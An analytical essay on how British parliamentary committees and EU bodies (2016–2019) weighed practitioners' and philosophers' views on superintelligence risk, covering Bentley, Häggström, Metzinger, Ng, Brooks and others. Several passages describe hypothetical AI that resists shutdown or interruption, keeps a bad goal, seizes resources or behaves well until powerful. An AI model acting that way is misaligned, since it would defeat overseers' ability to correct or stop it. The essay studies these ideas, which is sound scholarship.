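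The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) from its second session records that in June MPs asked four more people when general AI would arrive. They were an official at Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency; a partner at the consultancy Deloitte; a professor of education; and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford. The official said that some of what people see in science fiction films was probably a long way off. The Deloitte partner preferred to discuss the automation already happening in offices. MPs plainly did not think that only people who built AI could answer the question.

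Osborne also thought general AI "a very distant prospect", but he gave a technical reason. He said recent progress had come less from fundamental advances in algorithms than from gathering enough data to apply existing ones to narrow tasks. His example was translation, which people had long thought beyond automation, until researchers had enough text to train on. The example weakens his point a little, since it shows how badly people had underestimated what more data could do.

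### What the MPs kept

The committee adopted neither Jennings's forecast nor Cotton-Barratt's. It wrote that there was continuing debate about when general AI might be achieved and whether it was possible, and quoted "Professor Stephen Hawking and others", who had written that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "and potentially our worst mistake ever". One of the others was Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, but the MPs named him only in a footnote, so the warning looked like a physicist's. They then discussed robots, and the chapters that follow cover jobs, skills, bias, privacy and funding.

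The committee quoted Cotton-Barratt repeatedly in those chapters, on the need for "meaningful transparency" in automated decisions, on the benefits and privacy costs of AI in healthcare, and on who should help draw up rules. It also credited him with the remark that nobody really knew how a machine had beaten the best human Go player, although he was repeating a point from the engineers' session.

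In two places, the MPs applied what he had said about the long run to the present. He had argued that human-level AI deserved attention even if it was decades away. The committee cited that answer to support its statement that AI's legal and ethical issues needed attention now, partly because driverless cars and medical systems had already arrived. He had also said that Britain had "the intellectual leadership" in the small field of research on how to get good outcomes from AI that matched people in almost every domain. The committee quoted this as evidence that Britain was well placed to set good governance practices for robotics and AI, and concluded that the country was "world-leading" in considering AI's implications. Its two examples were the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, but it said almost nothing about the danger that had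 made them well known.

The MPs had a full statement of the argument in writing, from a philosopher. Huw Price, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, traced it to I. J. Good in a submission of April 2016. As Price, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, tells it, Good wanted a rough economic value for an ultraintelligent machine and started from an estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the economy. The machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "mega-Keynes":

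£10¹¹ × 10⁶ = £10¹⁷

Good added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that nobody could tell whether the enormous effect would be a gain or a loss.

Price also noted that a leading AI researcher had recently tried to calm people down by calling general AI "decades away", the sceptics' favourite phrase, but remarked that it might be *only* decades away. Whether that is reassuring depends on how long preparation takes, a difficulty the White House committee had already faced. Price warned the MPs against leaving the problem to another generation because it seemed too hard or "too much like science fiction".

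The committee cited Price in a footnote, alongside the Royal Society, for the statement that general AI did not yet exist. Its report began with Alan Turing's hope that machines would one day compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. Price had also sent it a 1951 line of Turing's, that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The committee did not quote it, although Turing worked in computing himself.

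Price did get something like the institution he wanted. He had asked for a standing body to monitor and advise on the long-term future of AI, and four research groups, including the Future of Humanity Institute, had jointly proposed a commission like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led on the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. The MPs recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence that would include philosophers and social scientists as well as computer scientists and engineers. But Price had wanted the body to focus explicitly on the long term, because he expected short-term concerns to crowd out everything else, whereas the MPs proposed that theirs study "recent and potential developments".

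The committee even took its working definition of AI, software that "specializes in a single area or task", from a futurist think tank. The definition came from *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (Karran, 2016), a submission on behalf of Transpolitica. It described narrow AI, which was also the subject of the report, so the MPs may not have noticed or cared what sort of group had written it.

The committee also addressed part of Bostrom's concern as an engineering problem. Under the heading of verification, it described work by Google DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. This is a small-scale version of the problem of a machine resisting correction. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute did the Oxford part of the work. The MPs also quoted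 the joint submission of AAAI and UKCRC, which represent AI researchers and British computing researchers, on the need to be able to prove and test the safety of AI systems before deploying them. Bostrom wants much the same for superintelligence, but the MPs treated it as an ordinary requirement for robots.

The Commons committee reached no verdict on superintelligence, so it did not defer to practitioners on the subject. When the report came out, Tania Mathias, the interim chair, said that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots of *Star Wars*, according to WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016). The government replied in January 2017. The Royal Society (2017) welcomed the government's signal that it would "draw on expertise" in setting principles and regulation for AI, but that phrase does not specify whose expertise.

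### The Lords and "out of kilter with reality"

In June 2017 the House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. The members took 223 written submissions, questioned 57 witnesses and had a data science company train them to program a neural network. In its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), the committee wrote that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". It said its members had discussed superintelligent machines but believed that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

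The inquiry's report defines general AI in one paragraph and sets it aside in another, on the ground that there had been "little to no progress" towards it. The source for this was written evidence from one computer scientist, Michael Wooldridge. Superintelligence comes up again in the report's account of public attitudes, as a remote threat that distracts people from more immediate ones.

The table lists everyone the Lords cited in footnotes to the definitions in chapter 1 and to the paragraph on Hollywood and superintelligence near the start of chapter 2. It counts each person or organisation once, by main occupation.

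| Cited witness | Occupation | What the Lords cited the witness for |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Wooldridge | Computer scientist | Little or no progress towards general AI |
| Toby Walsh | Computer scientist | Films and the press mislead the public; superintelligence is a remote distraction |
| John Naughton | Professor of the public understanding of technology | Superintelligence is a remote distraction |
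| Will Slocombe | Literary scholar | Films and the press mislead the public |
| Ocado | Online grocer that develops robots | Films and the press mislead the public |
| Foundation for Responsible Robotics | Non-profit group | Films and the press mislead the public |

Only three of the six address general AI or superintelligence directly, and two of those are AI researchers. None is a philosopher or works at an institute that studies existential risk. The sample is very small, and a footnote identifies the source of a sentence, which may not be what changed a peer's mind. Still, the Lords attributed the complaint about Hollywood to "many AI researchers and witnesses connected with AI development". That description fits Walsh and Ocado but hardly fits a literary scholar. The Lords seem to have extended the authority of people who build AI to others who agreed with them.

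The Lords did not take everything practitioners told them on trust. They reported that researchers feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, which could make their work harder. That fear gives researchers a reason to play down the dangers. Other witnesses told the Lords that scientists inflated AI's potential to win grants, and the statistician David Spiegelhalter asked why practitioners were not doing more to get the right stories into the press. The Lords treated these possible motives as a problem of public trust, and did not ask whether they should affect how much weight to give the same researchers on superintelligence.

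The committee's own history of the field includes a 1973 review of British AI research, which James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, wrote for the Science Research Council. He doubted that general-purpose AI would arrive in the twentieth century, if at all. Some AI researchers objected to how he conducted the inquiry, and especially to his not being an AI specialist. He was right about the twentieth century, while the American pioneer Marvin Minsky, who thought the problem would be solved "within a generation", was wrong. In the 1970s practitioners used an outsider's lack of expertise against a sceptic, but by 2018 people were discounting outsiders who thought general AI might come too soon. Lighthill's one success doesn't show that outsiders generally forecast better, but it is a reason not to decide whose forecast to trust by asking who has built an AI system.

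People who worked on long-term risk had plenty of access to the Lords. The members visited the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which Price directed, and received written evidence from it and from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In the latter's submission, *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Beard (2017) begins with AI's benefits and argues that their size and distribution should be a primary concern for the committee. Given that emphasis from researchers on existential risk, the peers can't take all the blame for concentrating on mundane issues. In a note about fraudulent emails, the peers also cited the Oxford and Cambridge institutes as co-publishers of a report on malicious uses of AI. The Lords, like the Commons, accepted these institutes as authorities on present-day problems.

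In June 2018, the ministers for science and for digital industries wrote to Clement-Jones that the government had found the report "well-informed and responsibly sensitive" to AI's many implications (Gyimah and James, 2018).

### When the subject was risk

Politicians who set out to discuss long-term dangers invited different people. On 19 July 2017, the day the Lords committee issued its call for evidence, two all-party parliamentary groups held a meeting on the question "How do we make AI safe for humans?" Such groups are informal and have no power to make policy. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* lists Bostrom among the speakers, with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, and Ed Felten, who had co-chaired the White House subcommittee. The astronomer Martin Rees, another co-founder of the Cambridge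 centre, chaired the meeting. Unlike at the Commons hearing, Bostrom could put his case to parliamentarians in person, with computer scientists there to answer him.

Another Lords committee later examined how the government assesses and plans for extreme risks, and reported in December 2021. It took evidence from Simon Beard, who had led the Cambridge centre's submission on AI, and Stephen Cave, the executive director of the Leverhulme Centre. Both trained as philosophers. Whether a philosopher counted as an expert on AI risk depended a good deal on whether the committee was investigating catastrophes, and so started with people who study them, or a technology, where the natural place to start is with the people who make it.

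By September 2021 the government had changed its language. Its National AI Strategy said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes this would bring to Britain and the world. "Non-aligned" is a term used by the researchers Cotton-Barratt had described to Chris Green in 2016, when they were still drawing up agendas. The strategy also made the Office for AI, a small unit in Whitehall, responsible for coordinating an assessment of long-term AI safety, including whether the government had enough in-house technical expertise. Ministers did not explain which premises they accepted or whose advice they had taken. They had accepted the concern as legitimate nearly two years before Hinton and Bengio signed the statement on extinction, so they cannot have been deferring to that change of mind among leading practitioners.

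## European expert groups in which philosophers had seats, 2017 to 2019

In October 2017 the European Parliament put a computer scientist, a statistician, a policy researcher and a philosopher on one panel and asked them the same question. The British committees had mostly asked different witnesses about different things, so the European case is better evidence of whether officials objected to philosophers in general or only to one claim that some of them made.

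On 19 October 2017, the European Parliament's Science and Technology Options Assessment panel (STOA), which advises MEPs on technology, held an event on whether it is rational to be optimistic about AI. María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish liberal MEP, had requested it. According to Boucher and Lawrie's *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (2017), Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, opened with a lecture on human progress. The next speakers were Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London; Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford; Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden; and Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz. Each of the four wrote an essay for the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), also published in Spanish as Bentley, Brundage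 and colleagues' *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (2018).

Philip Boucher, the official in charge of the collection, wrote that "no discipline has a monopoly on wisdom". In *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*, Boucher (2018) said that scientists and engineers were well placed to judge what is technically possible and "the limits of control mechanisms", while social scientists could explain how technology develops in society. He did not say what philosophers could contribute, but Metzinger's essay is as long as Bentley's, and Boucher let all four contributors write what they liked.

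### Bentley's three laws

Bentley's argument was a clear case of boundary work. He began by complaining that laypeople, politicians, philosophers and entrepreneurs all had opinions about AI, while the public rarely heard from "the people who understand AI the most", by which he meant the computer scientists and engineers who build and test it. He then divided AI into the real kind, such as voice assistants and fraud detection, and the superintelligent kind, which he called fiction.

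Bentley also gave reasons, which the engineers at the Commons hearing had mostly not done. In his essay, he presents them as three "laws" that summarise decades of AI research for non-specialists.

Bentley's first law is that intelligence develops only under the pressure of difficult problems. A police system for reading number plates would never get smarter, even if it could rewrite its own code, because its work requires nothing more. Bentley concluded that there would be no runaway AI and no singularity. The law is a good answer to the worry that a machine given only easy problems might become superintelligent by accident, but a weaker answer to Bostrom, because AI companies deliberately give their systems harder problems. Bentley himself wrote that AI would become as intelligent as people encouraged or forced it to be.

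His second law is that intelligence needs the right structure, so faster computers and more simulated neurons are not enough. He pointed out that no AI could use one method to process speech, drive a car, learn a complex video game, steer a running robot down a busy street, wash dishes and plan an investment strategy. That was true in 2018, but as Häggström (2021) later explained in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, there will by definition always be something that people do better until general AI arrives. The list therefore shows that general AI doesn't exist yet, but not much about how far away it is.

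Bentley supported the second law with a piece of mathematics called the No Free Lunch theorem. Roughly, it states that for any two algorithms A and B,

average score of A over all possible problems = average score of B over all possible problems

If every string of 0s and 1s is equally likely, any rule for guessing the next digit will be right half the time on average. Bentley took the no free lunch theorem, which generalizes this result, to mean that each new kind of problem needs its own algorithm. Häggström, who had published a paper on the theorem a decade earlier, objected that it applies only to a world with no structure. Real strings of digits, like real photographs and sentences, have patterns, and an algorithm that finds patterns can do well on many of them. The human brain handles all the tasks on Bentley's list, so the theorem can't rule out a machine that does the same.

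The third law is that intelligence requires exhaustive testing. Imagine a system that sorts objects by colour and can recognise ten colours. It has ten cases to get right. If it also recognises ten shades, it has 100. With n features that each take ten values,

number of cases = 10ⁿ

With 100 features, the number is 10¹⁰⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Bentley argued that testing time could therefore grow exponentially as systems became more intelligent, and that this would slow progress.

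Häggström replied that all engineering projects make do with partial testing, and asked Bentley to calculate how many cases the makers of Microsoft Word would have had to check. Bentley's own example supports Häggström's point. Google's driverless cars had covered about 2.8 million kilometres by June 2016, a tiny sample of what can happen on a road. The third law is sensible advice about when to trust a system, but it does not stop anyone from building or releasing one they haven't tested properly. Bostrom was worried, more or less, about a powerful system that nobody has tested properly.

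Bentley's confidence is also hard to reconcile with other things he wrote. At the workshop he had called it "entirely irrational to even conceive that [superintelligence] will emerge". But in a footnote he admitted that researchers did not know why some of their best methods worked or how to improve them. He also wrote that "we are terrible at predicting the future", and on that ground dismissed a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years. He could point to over-optimistic forecasts, such as one from 1961 by the computing pioneer Claude Shannon, who expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Those failures are a reason to expect delays, but they are weak evidence that superintelligence will never emerge.

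His argument about priorities was stronger. He asked where the new road tests for driverless cars were, and where the signals were to show pedestrians that a car had detected them. He also feared a familiar cycle in which grand claims attract money and regulation, AI disappoints, and research funding disappears. MEPs could have acted on most of this whatever they thought about superintelligence.

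### Häggström's two questions

Häggström separated the question of whether, when and how fast AI will become superintelligent from the question of what such a machine would be inclined to do. Bentley had treated them as one. The risk is real only if superintelligence is possible and might do something dangerous. In his essay for the collection, Häggström observed that Bentley and Pinker had seemed delighted to agree with each other in Brussels, although they disagreed with him for different reasons, Bentley because he rejected the possibility of superintelligence and Pinker because he rejected the idea that it might be dangerous.

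The difference matters when deciding whom to defer to. Bentley's experience of building AI is relevant to the first question. Pinker had no such experience, and he was disputing the claim about goals, which depends mostly on reasoning about agents in general.

On the first question, Häggström argued that evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible arrangement of matter for intelligence. Better arrangements probably exist, and a computer could in principle simulate one, so some program would be superintelligent. This leaves open how hard that program is to find. Häggström cited the survey by Müller and Bostrom that the White House committee had also used, in which leading researchers' median guess was 2050, with answers spread over the rest of the century and beyond. He thought superintelligence could take decades or centuries, or never arrive, and that the honest course was to say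 so. This modest conclusion seems much better supported than Bentley's.

On the second, he relied on Bostrom's account of goals and explained a part of it that people often find hard to believe. Suppose a very intelligent machine has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it considers switching to something more worthwhile, such as conserving ecosystems. It has to judge which goal is better while it still has the old one, so "better" means "leads to more paperclips", and it will almost certainly keep the goal it has. If this is right, nobody can count on a machine to abandon a bad goal as it gets smarter, and people would have to get the goal right beforehand. Häggström conceded that none of this was as secure as a mathematical theorem. He wanted work on it to begin because it might take decades, the same lead-time difficulty that the White House committee had run into.

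At the workshop, Pinker said that a machine might destroy people if its makers gave it the goal of surviving, and that the way to avoid this was "don't build such stupid systems!" Häggström was disappointed, because minutes earlier he had explained instrumental convergence, which means that nobody would need to give it that goal. In a 2019 passage that Häggström quotes, Pinker added that no one would ever implement a machine whose only goal was paperclips. That is surely true of paperclips, but the example stands for any goal that leaves out something important, and Pinker didn't say why people would always notice the omission in time.

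Pinker also thought it unwise to talk about the risk, because people already worried about nuclear war and climate change, and another global danger might make them give up on the future. Häggström replied that if the danger is imaginary, this argument is unnecessary, and if it is real, Pinker was recommending that people ignore something that could kill them all. Years later, in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough*, Häggström (2024) came to accept a related concern, that one kind of pessimism can be self-fulfilling. Companies and countries may hold back from building dangerous AI only if they believe that others will too, so telling everyone that cooperation is hopeless makes it less likely. People can take care to avoid this effect and still discuss the risk.

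Four days after the collection came out, Häggström attacked Bentley's essay on his blog. He asked why people who are good at developing AI should also be good at predicting its future, since people rarely claim that farmers have special insight into the future of agriculture. He also objected to Bentley speaking for AI experts in general. Russell and Murray Shanahan, both leading AI researchers, took the danger seriously, and surveys showed that the field was divided. This second objection seriously weakens Bentley's case, because even a reader who trusted only practitioners would still have had to choose between them.

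Häggström was not neutral. He called the essay "abysmally bad" and suggested that Bentley had written it because he was offended. In January 2019 he also criticized the Swedish philosopher Hans Ruin, who had written that superintelligence was unlikely, and remarked that being well read in Heidegger was of unclear relevance to AI futurology at best. In practice he judged people by whether they knew the literature on AI risk. That test is fairer than whether they had built something, but it favors the people who wrote the literature.

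Pinker endorsed the whole collection as the work of "real experts". On Twitter he then singled out the essay by "AI expert Peter Bentley".

### Fifteen recommendations and some conditional optimism

Metzinger, the philosopher on the panel, spent very little time on superintelligence. He thought AI called for sober risk management rather than a debate about optimism and pessimism. He made 15 recommendations, beginning with a European charter on AI that would lead to a global one. He expected that without common rules, research would move to countries with lax safety standards, much as companies move profits to avoid tax. He also wanted the EU to ban research on offensive autonomous weapons, look into a basic income, train more specialists in AI ethics and find ways to regulate faster.

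Metzinger's most unusual proposal was a ban on research that aims to create conscious machines or risks doing so. Such machines might suffer, and since software is easy to copy, they might suffer in enormous numbers. This risk is at least as speculative as anything in Bostrom's book, and Metzinger himself said it was probably a long way off.

Self-improving machines come up mainly as an example of a hard question, which is when it would be rational to give up a line of research altogether. Metzinger pointed to influenza researchers, who had voluntarily paused experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and thought AI researchers could in principle do the same. He ended with two principles from a policy paper he had co-written. One is that where experts disagree, nobody should be too sure of their own view. The other is that expensive precautions can be worth taking against unlikely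 dangers if enough is at stake, which is roughly to say that a precaution is worth its price when

probability of the harm × size of the harm × share of the risk removed > cost of the precaution

An official who uses the principle this way doesn't need to settle whether Bentley or Häggström is right. But anyone can use it to justify almost any expense by imagining a large enough catastrophe. Someone still has to judge whether the probability of the catastrophe is one in ten or one in a billion, and whether the precaution would work.

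Officials and foundations readily found a use for a philosopher who wrote like this. Stiftung Mercator's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a science policy paper published in Germany, included the 15 recommendations alongside chapters on computer security and the military.

The most hopeful essay came from Bostrom's institute. Brundage called his position conditional optimism. He assumed that people had solved the problem of controlling AI, which he considered essential in the long run, and asked how good things could then get. AI might speed up science, help countries check that their rivals were keeping to arms treaties, and let people live well without having to work. Eventually it might help them settle other planets. He stated that he was not predicting any of this and could not say with confidence that humans would survive to enjoy it.

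### What the Parliament's own writers took from the essays

Giménez Barbat wrote in her foreword that future AI laws had to be based on a dialogue with experts. She had invited people who disagreed with one another, and she took something different from each.

| Author | View of superintelligence | What Giménez Barbat took from the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Bentley | It will not emerge | The idea of AI as an existential threat is a myth, and robots wanting to rule the world are science fiction |
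| Brundage | People must solve the control problem first | AI will help build a prosperous society, and there is reason for great optimism if certain conditions hold |
| Häggström | It may come, and it could be catastrophic | A consultancy's estimate of AI's economic value |
| Metzinger | It may be rational to give up some research | Important difficulties, with practical recommendations for the EU |

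Häggström had mentioned the consultancy's figure in a paragraph on benefits, but his essay was mostly about catastrophe. The British MPs had treated Cotton-Barratt's evidence in much the same way. Giménez Barbat also warned against legislating for problems that don't exist, and attributed exaggerated fears of superintelligence to an ancestral tendency to pessimism.

Giménez Barbat's foreword left out the alarming claim about the distant future, but it accepted Bentley's "never", which is also a long-range forecast, and welcomed Brundage's society of leisure, which is decades away at the earliest. She did not sort the contributors by profession, since she treated the philosopher as a source of useful proposals. Pinker was similarly consistent. In Brussels he also dismissed the near-term danger of small drones that hunt people by facial recognition, arguing that only a madman would build them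 and that madmen don't run large engineering projects. Häggström answered that large teams of sane people had built nuclear weapons. For these two, at least, the dividing line was between reassuring and alarming conclusions. However, Giménez Barbat had arranged an event about rational optimism, and one MEP's foreword is not the position of the Parliament.

In two briefings for the Parliament, a year after the collection, Boucher instead contrasted AI that helps doctors find cancer with AI that might threaten humanity. Boucher (2019), in *Why artificial intelligence matters*, called the first a fact and the second "a speculated and unlikely future". He thought all kinds of AI were worth discussing, so his objection was to mixing up present and future. But both briefings describe that future in terms of self-replicating robots, and Boucher (2019), in *How artificial intelligence works*, wrote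 that these "could enslave humanity centuries from now". Neither the robots nor the date came from Häggström, who had written about a machine with a badly chosen goal and had given MEPs a survey with a median date of 2050. As with the "Terminator" question in the Commons, officials set aside a version of the risk that was easier to reject than the one they had been given.

### The Commission's expert group

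The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up its own High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018. It had 52 members from universities, business and civil society, according to Umeå University's *Expert Group presents draft ethics guidelines on AI* (2018). Metzinger was a member, as was Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who dismissed superintelligence and advised several official bodies. Members therefore did not have to be engineers, and the philosophers among them disagreed about AI in the long run.

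The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) came out on 18 December, with a notice that it was "without prejudice to the individual position of its members" on specific points. The public had until 1 February 2019 to respond, and the European Commission's consultation page, *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), records more than 500 comments. The group presented its final text in April 2019.

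The guidelines did mention long-term risks. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) summarised them for its clients and listed five "critical concerns". Four were about things that governments and companies could already do or soon would: identifying people without their consent, hiding that a system is an AI, scoring citizens en masse, and building lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth was "potential longer-term concerns", with three examples: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and general AI that improves itself repeatedly without supervision. The first example is the danger Metzinger had put to the Parliament, and the last is what Good called an intelligence explosion.

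The EU High-Level Expert Group, an official advisory group that included industry, put the central idea of the superintelligence argument on the same list as citizen scoring. It neither dismissed the idea as science fiction nor excluded it for being alarming. It did separate concerns by time, and it grouped the long-term ones in a single entry at the end. The practical part of the guidelines covered systems that people were already building. Digital Watch's *EU High-Level Expert Group presents ethics guidelines for AI* reports that the final version called for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it. A company could check a hiring program or a medical scanner against such requirements, but nobody in 2019 knew what it would mean for an AI that redesigns itself to meet them.

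## How the line between experts and outsiders was drawn in public debate

Many officials heard the superintelligence argument in the news before any witness explained it. The chair of the Commons inquiry began with Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon", and *Wired*'s editor raised Musk's worries with Obama. By then AI practitioners had spent two years answering Musk, Stephen Hawking and Nick Bostrom in interviews and essays. They mostly gave four answers: the people sounding the alarm did not build AI, the danger belonged to science fiction or philosophy, discussing it distracted from harms that were already happening, and it was too far off to matter. Someone could accept all but the second and still think that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous.

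### "They don't work in AI themselves"

In November 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the Roomba maker iRobot, told people not to worry about AI. In an essay that Robohub (2014) republished as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, he attributed the alarm partly to "high profile people who are in tech but not AI". In July 2017 he told the news site TechCrunch that the alarmists had one thing in common: "they don't work in AI themselves". The law professor Ryan Calo (2017) cited the remark in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a primer for policymakers.

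An early 2015 interview with Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, was headlined as the case against killer robots "from a guy actually working on artificial intelligence". Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015), which reported on the interview, introduced Ng as someone who builds AI systems for a living. In *Remarks on AI* (2017), Daniela Rus, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, divided people into those who fear AI and those who are excited by it. She belonged to the second group and thought it part of her job to give the first "some perspective".

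Musk also questioned a critic's expertise. In July 2017, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited, according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk Says Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of AI Is Limited* (2017). Neither man was an AI researcher, though both ran companies that employed AI researchers.

Brooks's remark was too sweeping as a description of who was worried. Calo wrote that claims of a coming AI apocalypse came "almost exclusively" from people like Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, who lacked work experience in the field. In a footnote, he named Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, as one of a "handful" of exceptions. On the next page, he mentioned attending several events where established computer scientists voiced some version of the doomsday scenario.

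Brooks also weakened his own case. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found no difference between expert and non-expert predictions. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". That conclusion also applies to his own claim, in the same essay, that malevolent AI was nothing to worry about for the next few hundred years.

Brooks's technical reasons were better. A Roomba does not know that people exist and treats a person in its path like any other obstacle. Deep learning could pick out videos of cats without giving a machine any idea of what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. Engineers had built winged aircraft for over a century before anyone could make one land on a branch, and that advance did not come from more computing power. Brooks would not take talk of simulating a human brain seriously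 until a simulated brain could produce all the behaviour of a simple worm. These are good evidence that the systems of 2014 were a long way from human intelligence, and a roboticist is well placed to give it, but they don't show how many years it would take to get there.

### Films and philosophers

Brooks traced the fear back through films, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) to *I, Robot* (2004), in which a computer decides that humans can't be trusted and starts killing them. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, made a similar point in 2017 when he joked that computers do not have testosterone, a remark Calo repeats. LeCun meant that intelligence does not automatically bring a desire to dominate.

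Bostrom agrees with that, but he worries that a machine could seek control over resources without any such desire, because that control is useful for almost any goal. In his slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell listed "spontaneous malevolence" among the public's misconceptions and wrote that one need assume "only competent decision making". For example, a machine told to cure cancer is more likely to succeed if nobody switches it off. The testosterone joke is a reply to the films, but to answer this argument LeCun would have had to explain how a machine could be very good at pursuing a goal and yet indifferent to being stopped.

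Calo did address the scenario of a machine with a badly chosen goal. He objected that the doomsayers' system had to be primitive enough to hold a single arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, yet advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. He thought this combination about as unlikely as a machine seeking world domination. Existing programs do combine a single goal with superhuman skill, but only in narrow domains like Go, so they don't settle the matter. Calo seems to have assumed that a mind with broad abilities would also acquire broader aims. Whether it would is an old philosophical question, and the engineers he relied on had no special evidence about it.

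He also introduced Bostrom, who is Swedish, as "a British speculative philosopher". In a footnote he added that Bostrom elsewhere argues that we probably live in a computer simulation run by our descendants. He reasoned that if AI is going to kill everyone, there will be no descendants to run the simulation, so Bostrom must be "wrong about something". But Bostrom's simulation paper concludes only that at least one of three things is true, one of which is that species like ours nearly always die out before they can run such simulations. The footnote is partly a joke, but it makes Bostrom sound like a crank to readers who haven't read *Superintelligence*.

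The word "speculative" was reasonable. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) themselves used it to describe superintelligence in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. It applies equally to a forecast that nothing dangerous will happen for centuries. Dejan Grba (2025), an artist and scholar who connects studies of existential risk with futurism and science fiction, observes that speculation about AI also drives the AI industry's practices.

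### Attention as a scarce resource

In a 2016 article for *The New York Times*, Kate Crawford of Microsoft complained that warnings by "luminaries like Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom" had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this worry "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as racial bias in software that courts use to assess defendants. She and Calo also made this complaint together. In his primer, Calo considered the harm of neglecting present problems the strongest argument against dwelling on superintelligence. He quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who thought the real problem was that computers are too stupid and have already taken over the world.

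Seth Baum (2016) replied within months in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, arguing that some work helps with both current AI problems and superintelligence risk. A military drone should not kill civilians while hunting terrorists, and a superintelligence built to trade shares should not attack people to improve its returns. The danger in both cases is that a machine pursuing its goal does damage its makers never wanted, and nobody yet knew a general way to prevent that. But the overlap is only partial. For example, auditing sentencing software for racial bias would do little to expose a machine that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to cause harm.

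The biases Crawford described were real, but official documents of the time show little sign that attention to one danger reduced attention to another, as she claimed. The White House gave superintelligence about a page in 2016, and Baum reports that many speakers at its public events that year urged a focus on short-term concerns. Even AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, which is hostile to the whole subject, says that until a few years ago "AI risks" meant "actual, proven risks" to policymakers. Musk's $10 million for research on keeping AI safe was about one percent of what the federal government spent on unclassified AI research in 2015. Crawford may have been right about newspapers, where killer robots had an obvious advantage over sentencing software in attracting attention.

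The argument is still used, sometimes in a milder form. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp write that they also take long-term risks seriously but object to "longtermist abstractions".

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known line of the debate came from an interview with Ng. Jezebel's copy of the article, *The case against killer robots*, quotes him as saying that he doesn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". The forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* has a longer extract, in which he agreed that the problem might be pressing in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years but thought it was "just not productive to work on that right now". The interviewer remarked that Ng had not answered the question.

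Ng kept using the comparison. In *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Higginbotham (2016) describes hearing it at a conference in San Francisco in March 2016, by which time Ng had replaced "AI turning evil" with "killer robots". A year later, Ng added that there was no clear path to AI becoming sentient (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017), though Bostrom's argument doesn't require AI to be evil or sentient.

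Andrew Ng compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Mars would fill up slowly and the settlers would see it happening, but the two sides disagree about whether a dangerous AI would also arrive slowly and visibly. Nobody in 2015 was spending billions to overpopulate Mars, while Baidu was paying Ng to make AI more capable.

He gave a technical reason for expecting a long wait. Translation systems had been trained on far more parallel text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it, so he concluded that the human learning algorithm must be very different. He was probably right about that, but larger networks and more text closed most of the gap in translation without anyone finding the human algorithm.

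Russell replied to this sort of argument with an imaginary email in which a superior alien civilisation warns humanity that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. It gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. Russell thought that control would only get harder to arrange, because commercial and military momentum would grow and because shared standards, let alone global rules, take a long time to agree. However, the aliens in his example have announced that they are coming, and Ng doubted that dangerous AI was coming.

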